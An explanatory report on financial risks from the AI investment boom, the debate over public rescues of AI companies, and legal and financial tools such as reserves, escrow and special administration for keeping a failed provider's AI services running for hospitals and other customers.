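Investors were already nervous about these funds by April 2026, for reasons that went well beyond AI. Five large managers, including Blue Owl, limited withdrawals, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. A limit protects a fund from having to sell everything at once, but an insurer counting on the money then has to find it elsewhere. The IMF thought at the time the wider effects could be contained.

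### Why falling share prices might not cause a crisis

The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 destroyed trillions of dollars of share value, but the American recession of 2001 was mild and there was no general banking crisis. The losses in 2008 did far more damage because banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages. If a shareholder buys $100 of shares with their own money and the shares halve in value, they lose $50 but owe nobody anything. If a bank had lent them $90 of the $100, the bank would lose up to $40.

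Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, applied this reasoning to AI in October 2025. Companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system, according to *IMF*, a Swedish news article from Realtid. In April 2026, the IMF still thought an AI slowdown would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October, it listed an AI correction as one of its three main risks, alongside government bonds and cyberattacks.

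The correction could be triggered by "growing evidence" that companies can deliver AI with less investment, or that the economic gains may be smaller than expected, according to the IMF report quoted in Global News' *IMF warns about major economic risks* (2026). Lower investment needs would make AI cheaper for deployers, but would be bad for anyone who had lent money to build data centres that nobody needed.

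Investors have also borrowed more to buy shares. Realtid reports that hedge funds' share positions and borrowing against shares have grown from 10 to about 15 percent of advanced economies' output since 2024. Suppose a hedge fund buys AI shares with $1 billion of its own money and $3 billion of borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20 percent of its holdings. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the holdings are worth $3.6 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $600 million, or 16.7 percent. To get back to 20 percent, the fund has to sell $600 million of shares, a sixth of what it owns. Those sales can push prices down and force other funds to sell. The IMF gave the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had to sell in July after losses on concentrated AI positions bought with borrowed money.

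A large enough fall in share prices can damage the economy even without borrowing, because people spend less when they feel poorer. Common Dreams put American households' loss from Nvidia's fall in November 2026 at about $1.2 trillion, based on a rough assumption about how many shares they own. If households cut annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a common estimate, total spending falls by $36 billion, or less than 0.2 percent. In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households over $20 trillion. At the same rate, spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 3 percent, which could cause a recession even if no bank failed.

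Gourinchas's argument was reasonable for the industry he described, but it has weakened as the industry has borrowed more. It still applies fairly well to the hyperscalers, which earn large profits from other businesses, but least well to younger AI developers and the data-centre companies that depend on them.

### The argument over a rescue

The argument became public on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, discussed paying for chips at a Wall Street Journal conference. She suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper. Later that day she wrote that the word had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

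David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the United States had at least five leading model developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

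OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help in a letter to the White House on 27 October. It proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and offering grants, loans or loan guarantees to companies that make equipment such as electrical transformers. Guaranteeing a transformer factory's loans is different from guaranteeing OpenAI's debts, and the factory would still be useful if OpenAI failed. But the public would still lose money if the factory's business had depended on an AI boom that ended.

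Sacks's reply is persuasive about customers, who can often find a model of similar ability from another company. It is less persuasive about lenders, because a healthy rival has no duty to rent the failed company's data centre. It also holds only if the rivals are still healthy, and if investors withdraw from AI altogether, all five developers could need money in the same month.

In September 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the AI ecosystem as a whole was becoming too big to fail. In October, progressives in the House of Representatives addressed rescues in a draft resolution.

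Politicians find it hard to keep a promise not to rescue companies in a crisis. On 29 September 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion plan to rescue the banks. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 9 percent that day, and the House passed a revised plan four days later. Congress could repeal even a law against AI rescues. Legislators would find it easier to keep their word if they knew that hospitals and benefits offices would still have a working service the morning after an AI company failed.

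### Whether Nvidia got a bailout

In November 2026, Zachary Basu of Axios called President Trump's intervention to restore Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". Common Dreams reported that one unnamed source told Axios that people close to the president saw it the same way. Trump's call for Huang's return, the reinstatement and the $952 billion rise in Nvidia's market value that day are on the public record, but the claim about the president's circle rests on that one source.

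"Bailout" usually means public money or a guarantee for a company that can't pay its debts, so the word doesn't fit Nvidia, which was solvent and received neither. Trump did protect shareholders from a loss, which is one effect of a bailout. No deployer's service was in danger, because Nvidia's chips would have worked just as well under another chief executive.

The episode therefore points to pressure for a rescue that has little to do with users. In October, Nvidia alone made up 8 percent of the S&P 500, and the bank JPMorgan counted AI-linked companies as nearly half of the index's value. Millions of Americans hold their pensions in funds that track it. Even a government with a perfect plan for keeping every AI service running might want to stop share prices from falling. A plan for the services can at least remove the excuse that saving shareholders is the only way to protect hospitals.

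### The case for public support, and the objections

Public support makes the most sense when a sound company can't borrow because lenders have panicked. Suppose an AI company will earn enough by September to repay a $1 billion loan, but the loan falls due in March and no bank will renew it. A government that lends the company the money and is repaid in September has prevented a pointless failure at little cost. But in a panic, officials will struggle to tell this company apart from one that will never earn enough, because both ask for the same loan.

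Supporters can also argue that a failed AI company would be hard to put back together, because its researchers would scatter and half-built data centres might stand empty. If a government considers AI vital to national security, it may fear that a foreign rival would hire the staff or buy the technology. These are reasons to preserve the teams, buildings and models, but a government can do that without protecting the company's owners. When General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009, the American government financed a new company, which bought the factories and brands it wanted and was operating within about six weeks. The old shareholders lost their investment, but taxpayers still lost roughly $10 billion on the rescue.

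From the left, Senator Bernie Sanders objects that the owners of AI companies would keep the gains from the boom and leave the public with the losses. He wants the companies' wealthy executives to pay for any rescue. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, objected to the Nvidia intervention mainly because he saw no rules or accountability in it. Sanders also said that the value of Anthropic, which had just listed its shares, had risen above $2 trillion and then fallen by more than a quarter over fears that rating agencies would class its debt as junk. If he is right, an AI company can lose investors' confidence much faster than a hospital can switch AI suppliers.

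Free-market critics object instead that a rescue keeps money, chips and engineers in a company that used them badly, when its rivals could use them better. Sacks's reply to OpenAI relied on this point. The critics also object that a rescue lets officials choose winners, and that companies will then spend money on influencing those officials.

Both sides want investors to bear their own losses, and the Nvidia intervention went against both positions. Neither side has said much about who would run a failed company's service while its customers switched to another provider. Even if Sanders penalized executives and Sacks let rivals compete, a hospital that needs ten weeks to approve a new model would still have no service during that time.

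### What a service needs to outlive its owner

Several existing legal and financial tools each supply part of what a new operator would need to keep a failed company's model running.

| Tool | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution plan | A list of essential services and everything each one needs | Money and legal powers |
| Ring-fenced reserve | Cash for machines and staff | Someone with authority to spend it |
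| Escrow | A copy of the model and instructions for running it | Machines and people |
| Step-in rights | Another operator's right to take over | A way to settle disputes between customers |
| Special administration | A manager whose first duty is to the service | Enough cash, if the reserve is too small |

Large American banks have written resolution plans, often called living wills, since 2012. An AI company's plan would name the services that critical sectors use, then list the models, data centres, contracts and people behind each one. The company could go further and put these into a separate subsidiary, and keep its research and riskier borrowing in the parent. If the parent went bankrupt, the subsidiary could keep serving customers. The arrangement fails if the subsidiary has guaranteed the parent's debts, or if the only people who can repair the model work for the parent.

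The British government had no plan for the failure of Carillion, a company that built roads, cleaned hospitals and served school meals, when it collapsed in January 2018. The government paid to keep these services going while it found new suppliers, and the National Audit Office estimated the cost to taxpayers at £148 million. The government has since asked suppliers of its most critical services to provide the information it would need if they failed.

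A ring-fenced reserve is money that can be used only for the service. Creditors may be able to take money held in a company's ordinary bank accounts. In May 2025, a lender took $37 million from the accounts of Builder.ai, a British start-up that sold AI tools for making apps, leaving it with about $5 million. The company soon entered insolvency. To protect the reserve from creditors, an independent trustee should hold it for customers, with written conditions for releasing it. It is better to release the money when, for example, the company has less than three months of cash than to wait for bankruptcy, when the staff and some of the customers may already have left.

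Software customers have long used escrow, in which a neutral company stores a program's source code and releases it to them if the supplier fails. For an AI service, the deposit would need to include the model's weights, the software that runs them, the safety filters and the operating instructions. The provider would have to replace the deposit whenever it updated the model. The escrow company should also load the files onto other machines and check that they give the same answers as the live service, since a deposit with one missing file may be useless.

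Under American bankruptcy law, a customer that has licensed software can keep using it even if the bankrupt supplier cancels the licence, though nobody has to maintain it. A hospital that only sends requests to a provider's machines probably has no licensed software to keep, so it needs a contract that gives it the right to continued service.

Step-in rights let someone else take over a failing company's work. Lenders to toll roads and power stations often have these rights so they can replace a bad operator instead of closing the project. Microsoft had something similar with OpenAI. After Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had the legal rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Smaller customers can't each have this right. If 300 hospitals could each take over the same model, they would have to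 agree on one operator in the first hours of a crisis. They could instead name the operator beforehand and have the cloud company sign the agreement, so that it can't refuse to deal with that operator.

### Special administration and the case of Bulb

In an ordinary insolvency, an administrator works for the company's creditors. If they would recover more from an immediate shutdown of a service, the administrator may have little choice but to shut it down. In special administration, the administrator has to keep an essential service running, and creditors' interests come second. Britain created a version for energy suppliers in 2011 and first used it in 2021, for Bulb.

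Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.5 million households. In 2021, wholesale prices rose far above the legal cap on what it could charge. More than two dozen smaller suppliers also failed that year, and the regulator moved their customers to other companies. Bulb had too many customers for that, so in November a court appointed administrators from the consulting firm Teneo. The government lent Bulb money to buy energy. Households stayed with Bulb and didn't have to do anything. Octopus Energy took over the business in December 2022.

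The cost was hard to predict. In November 2022, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected the public to spend £6.5 billion. Wholesale prices then fell, and Octopus said in 2024 that it had repaid almost £3 billion of support. The administrators had bought energy at current prices, whereas a commercial supplier would normally fix prices in advance, so another winter of rising prices could have made the bill much larger.

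Moving customers would be harder with a failed AI company, because they depend on a particular model and have to test a new one before they switch. Bulb's customers could get the same electricity from any supplier, and the wires kept delivering it after Bulb failed. On the other hand, the administrator of an AI company wouldn't have to buy fuel in a volatile market. The main cost would be computing, often at prices the company had already agreed.

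Britain's rules for critical third parties require suppliers to plan for the end of a service but don't provide for a special administrator. A law for AI would need to define which services qualify, let the administrator keep the cloud contracts, and allow a transfer to a new operator without every customer's consent. It should also let the administrator switch off a model that the authorities consider dangerous. Without that power, a law meant to protect hospitals could keep a harmful model running after its developer had failed.

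### What a six-month wind-down costs

Suppose an AI company fails while it is serving several hundred hospitals and public offices. Its service costs $100 million a month to run and brings in $70 million. Customers need six months to move elsewhere, so keeping the service open until then requires $180 million to cover the shortfall of $30 million a month.

The $100 million covers computing, support and security, but no research. This makes a wind-down much cheaper than you might expect from the company's losses. A company that also spent $300 million a month on training new models would lose $330 million a month, and the administrator could cut that to $30 million on the first day by stopping the training.

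But the $180 million figure is right only if every customer stays and pays until the last day. If customers leave evenly over the six months, monthly revenue falls from $70 million in the first month to under $12 million in the last, and total revenue is $245 million instead of $420 million. Some costs fall too, because the service needs fewer machines. In the table, $40 million of the monthly cost is assumed to vary with use and $60 million is assumed to be fixed.

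| Assumptions | Money needed |
|---|---|
| All customers stay for six months | $180 million |
| Customers leave evenly, and costs stay the same | $355 million |
| Customers leave evenly, and some costs fall with use | $255 million |
| The same, with $10 million a month to keep staff | $315 million |
| The same, but moving takes nine months | $480 million |

The simple estimate is therefore too low by more than half in the last case. A regulator sizing a reserve should start from how long the slowest important customers take to leave, because the fixed costs continue until those customers have left. The regulator could also shorten the wind-down by making them rehearse a move. Cutting it from nine months to six saves $165 million in this example.

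A $480 million reserve costs the company $24 million a year, or a little under 3 percent of revenue, if the company borrows at a rate five percentage points higher than the reserve earns. Providers could reduce this cost by sharing a fund. Ten similar companies would need $4.8 billion if each kept its own reserve, while a shared fund of $960 million would cover any two failures. A shared fund works well if companies fail for separate reasons, but a crash in AI investment could make several fail at once, and the fund couldn't cover a third.

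The administrator could also raise prices. If half of the customers left immediately, revenue could stay at $70 million if the rest paid twice as much. A bank might accept that for three months, but a small hospital might not be able to pay and could lose the service even if the plan worked for everyone else.

### When staff leave and bills fall due

Engineers at a failing AI company can find other work quickly. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. The threat ended when Altman returned, and the service kept running, but a bankrupt company would have no similar way to keep its staff. The administrator needs to know which employees can run and repair the model, and to promise them a bonus payable only when the wind-down ends. The $10 million a month in the table could give 400 people $25,000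 a month each, though rivals may still offer more. Clear written instructions and a second team trained by the future operator would provide some protection against departures.

When 2e2, a British technology company with its own data centres, went into administration in 2013, nobody had reserved money for the bills. Its administrators asked large customers for £40,000 each and small ones for £4,000 to keep the machines on, and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. Customers who didn't pay risked losing access to their own records.

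British law now limits suppliers' ability to cancel contracts just because a customer is insolvent, and American bankruptcy law has similar limits. But the administrator still has to pay from the first day for whatever it uses, and the supplier may want the money in advance. If computing costs $60 million a month and the cloud company asks for two months up front, the administrator needs $120 million before it has collected anything from customers. The service can stop in the first week if the cash arrives too late, even if the total in the table is right.

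The cloud company that hosts the service may also be one of the failed company's investors, or sell a competing model. It might want to keep the service running to collect hosting fees, or shut it down to win the customers. The cloud company has more to gain from agreeing to host the service after a failure if it signs while the AI company is healthy, so regulators should ask for the agreement then.

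### Who should hold the weights

A copy of a model's weights can protect customers if the AI company goes bankrupt, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. In 2024, researchers at RAND identified 38 ways attackers might steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into buildings. If 300 hospitals each received a copy, the weights would be only as secure as they were at the least careful hospital.

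Leaving the model's weights where they already run and giving the new operator control of those machines is safer than moving the weights. A backup copy can be encrypted, with the key split into three parts held by the provider, the escrow company and a regulator. If any two parts can open the file, the escrow company and regulator can recover the model together after the provider fails, but neither can do it alone. The model still can't run if the original data centre shuts down and no other secure one has room, so the plan should name a second site.

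Another danger of a bankruptcy sale is that the highest bidder may be the wrong owner. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, state officials objected that a buyer might acquire millions of people's genetic data. A non-profit led by the company's founder eventually bought it for $305 million. A powerful AI model might attract bids from a foreign government acting through a private buyer, or from a company that planned to remove the model's safeguards. The administrator should be able to refuse such buyers, and to delete the weights if no suitable buyer appears. Lenders would recover less and would probably charge AI companies slightly more in future, but this is acceptable if the alternative is selling a dangerous model to whoever pays most.

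### When several companies fail together

A wind-down gives customers time to move, which helps only if another provider can take them. If several AI developers run out of money in the same month, their customers compete for the remaining providers and the same engineers. The surviving companies may be too worried about their own finances to take over a rival's service.

A financial crash leaves the machines intact. When telecommunications companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, their cables stayed in the ground and new owners used them cheaply. If demand for AI fell, data centres would have spare chips, and a failed company's administrator could probably rent them for less. This makes a financial failure easier to manage than a fire or a faulty update, unless lenders lock the buildings while they argue over who owns the chips.

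Governments sometimes don't use the plans they have made for a company's failure. Switzerland had rules for winding up its largest banks, but when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the authorities feared that using them would set off a wider crisis. They instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, supported by public guarantees. This kept the bank's services running but left Switzerland with one even larger bank. Officials facing several failing AI companies could be similarly tempted to ask the strongest one to buy the others.

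Public money may still be necessary if the reserves run out. The government can lend it to the administrator and require repayment before the company's older debts. Suppose the government lends the full $480 million, the company owes $10 billion to others, and its assets later sell for $2 billion. If the public loan is repaid first, taxpayers get all $480 million back and the other lenders share $1.52 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar owed. If all the debts rank equally, taxpayers recover only about $92 million. Lenders who know they will be repaid second have a reason to check whether the company has a reserve and a tested plan before lending to it.
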